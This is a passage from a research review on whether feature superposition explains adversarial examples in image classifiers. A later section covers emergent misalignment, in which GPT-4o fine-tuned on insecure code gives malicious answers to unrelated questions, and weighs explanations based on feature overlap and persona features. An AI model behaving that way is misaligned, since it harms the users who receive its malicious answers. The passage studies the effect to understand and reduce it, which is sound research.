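Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could check the true answer after any change. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network squeezes the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. To raise the score of class b relative to class a as much as possible, an attacker should change input i in proportion to

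wᵢ · (r_b − r_a),

where wᵢ is the input's direction and r_a and r_b are the readout vectors of the two classes. Evidence for a third class therefore changes too, whenever its direction overlaps with the difference between r_b and r_a.

The researchers compared this prediction with the changes found by projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the network's error. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored 0.

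This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. The formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and the attack follows gradients, so in a linear network the two should agree with or without superposition. Changing the number of dimensions gives better evidence. When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Each class's score then reflected the evidence for that class without interference, so any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true answer.

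Adding classes to a layer of fixed width had the opposite effect. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 per cent for two classes to 11.1 per cent for eight. The number of classes itself could explain a little of this drop, since accuracy was only 92 per cent for five classes even with five dimensions.

Superposition could also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. In the same task, networks trained on uncorrelated inputs arranged their features differently each time, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred between them. When correlations linked all the classes in a cycle, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98 per cent transferred.

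### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For each attack, they used the overlaps between class vectors to predict how much it would push the image towards each class other than the original and the target. The correlation between predicted and actual pushes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

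The classifier with ten dimensions was far more accurate on normal images than the one with two (89 against 58 per cent), but only slightly more accurate under attack (13.8 against 11.5 per cent). If overlap between classes were the main cause of vulnerability, it should have been much harder to fool. The researchers take this as a sign that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. Giving every class its own dimension stopped all attacks in the artificial task but hardly helped here. The attacks could still exploit overlapping features in earlier layers, where nobody knows the full list of features, or they could exploit something else.

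Classifiers without a narrow layer provide similar evidence. When stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions such a classifier effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But the correlation was 0.14 at the weight decay the researchers used in their other experiments. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

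### Training networks to resist attacks

Another approach is to make networks more robust and see whether superposition declines. The usual way to make them more robust is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data.

Gorton and Lewis adversarially trained toy autoencoders that had 100 features and 20 dimensions. The training lowered both the networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples and the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. However, robust networks were often less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would suggest, and vulnerability dropped when features formed opposite pairs. The arrangement of the features therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

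Gorton and Lewis also studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They could not count the features directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust versions better. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, and write that they have no other hypothesis for the lower error. But overlap alone does not cause reconstruction error. Another hypothesis is that adversarial training reduces the dense structure that autoencoders struggle to reconstruct.

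In the last layer, strong attacks also raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351. Interference would cause this, but so might any input unlike the autoencoder's training images.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different result with another measure. They train a sparse autoencoder, calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation, and define the number of effective features as

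F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four latents with equal shares count as four features. If one has 97 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this feature count, F, by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. A value above 1 means that features have to share neurons.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could increase the number of effective features while making the network more robust on simple tasks with plenty of capacity, but that it reduced the number on complex tasks or in small networks. The pattern appeared in several architectures and image datasets, and they conclude that it contradicts the simple idea that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples.

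The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gorton and Lewis worked with toy networks that had five features for every dimension, and with an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes. Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features in both. The studies disagree about simple tasks, where Bereska and colleagues found more effective features in networks that were harder to fool.

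How much this counts against superposition depends on what F measures. In toy models, F correlated strongly (0.94) with a known measure of superposition, but it is calculated only from how evenly activation is spread over the latents, not from the angles between their directions. It also has the problems of counting features with a dictionary. A robust network could use more features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains less from their overlap. Neither study measured the overlaps between a real network's own features, on which the proposed mechanism depends.

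### Brittle patterns as a rival explanation

Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different cause of adversarial examples in 2019. Images contain patterns that help predict the right label but are easy to disturb, and classifiers learn them because they improve accuracy. The team altered images to make a classifier see the wrong class, labelled them with that wrong class, and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier performed well on normal images, so the alterations must have contained something useful for recognising the class.

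Gorton and Lewis can account for this result too. If an attack works by activating many real features that interfere with the target, a network trained on attacked images could learn those features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern could be brittle or robust, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the answer.

If interference is the only cause of adversarial vulnerability, a network with enough dimensions for all its features should be robust, whereas if brittle patterns in the data are the cause, it would remain vulnerable. The artificial task supports interference, but its data contained no brittle patterns. The image classifiers with one dimension per class remained vulnerable, as the brittle-pattern explanation predicts, but their earlier layers may still have had too few dimensions for their features. Both causes could operate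 in the same network.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found the same effect under a range of other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

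Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain it by overlap between features. Suppose fine-tuning strengthens a feature by adding ηwₐ to the activation vector, where wₐ is the feature's direction and η is the amount. The readout of a harmful feature with the direction w_h then changes by

η(wₐ · w_h).

If the two directions have length 1 and an overlap of 0.4, the harmful feature rises 40 per cent as much as the intended one, even though no training example mentions it.

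Random directions in a wide layer barely overlap, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. Crowding alone would therefore strengthen some harmful features very slightly and weaken others. Fine-tuning would produce consistent misbehaviour only if the features in the training data were systematically close to harmful ones. We would expect this on the correlation account, since insecure code and malicious advice may have related features. But related features can overlap even in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature, as the word embeddings in the derivation of the calendar circle do. The explanation therefore requires overlap, but not necessarily more features than dimensions.

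To test this, Minegishi and colleagues removed the training examples closest to harmful features before fine-tuning. The number of misaligned outputs fell by about a third, from 87 to 57. Removing examples at random helped much less, so having less training data does not explain the drop. Using a language model to judge which examples to remove worked about as well as using distance.

That last comparison makes the result harder to interpret. If a judge that reads only the text can achieve a similar reduction, the distance filter may work by removing the examples with the most harmful content, which should help under almost any explanation. About two thirds of the misaligned outputs also remained, possibly because the filter missed some features.

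Other accounts explain the misbehaviour without any accidental spread from one feature to another. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and found several "misaligned persona" features. One of these, a toxic persona feature, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. On this account, fine-tuning on bad code teaches the model to act like the kind of character who would write it. The persona feature could still share dimensions with other features, but the explanation doesn't depend on that.

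In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) asked why the model doesn't learn to misbehave only in the kinds of cases its training data show. They found that it can learn this narrower behaviour if the training loss also includes a KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Without that term, the model learns general misalignment, which achieves a lower loss and better withstands small disturbances. Training may therefore favour broad misbehaviour because it is the easier solution, rather than produce it as a side effect of overlap.

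To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change the overlap while keeping the examples the same. For instance, they could adjust each training update so that it no longer moves activations along the directions of known harmful features. The overlap account would gain support if the model still learned the narrow task but misbehaved less elsewhere, and if blocking the same number of unrelated directions had no such effect. Even this test could not fully exclude the persona account, because blocking the direction of a toxic persona would also block the persona.

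### From sufficient cause to actual cause

Researchers can show that superposition is sufficient for an effect by adding it to a network they fully control and seeing whether the effect appears. This kind of evidence is good for adversarial examples, where accuracy under attack falls sharply as classes outnumber dimensions, and for loss scaling, where storing all the features produces the 1/m law for very different frequency distributions. For fine-tuning, a change to one feature could spread to others because their directions overlap, but how much it spreads depends on overlaps that researchers have to measure in the model itself.

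To show that superposition causes the effect in ordinary networks, researchers would have to reduce superposition there and see the effect shrink. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not do this in real models. Liu and colleagues compared existing language models without changing their overlaps, and Minegishi and colleagues changed the training data. The closest attempt gave each of an image classifier's ten classes its own dimension, but the classifier remained almost as easy to fool. That experiment changed only one layer, so a stronger test would have to reduce interference throughout the network without reducing what the network can recognise.
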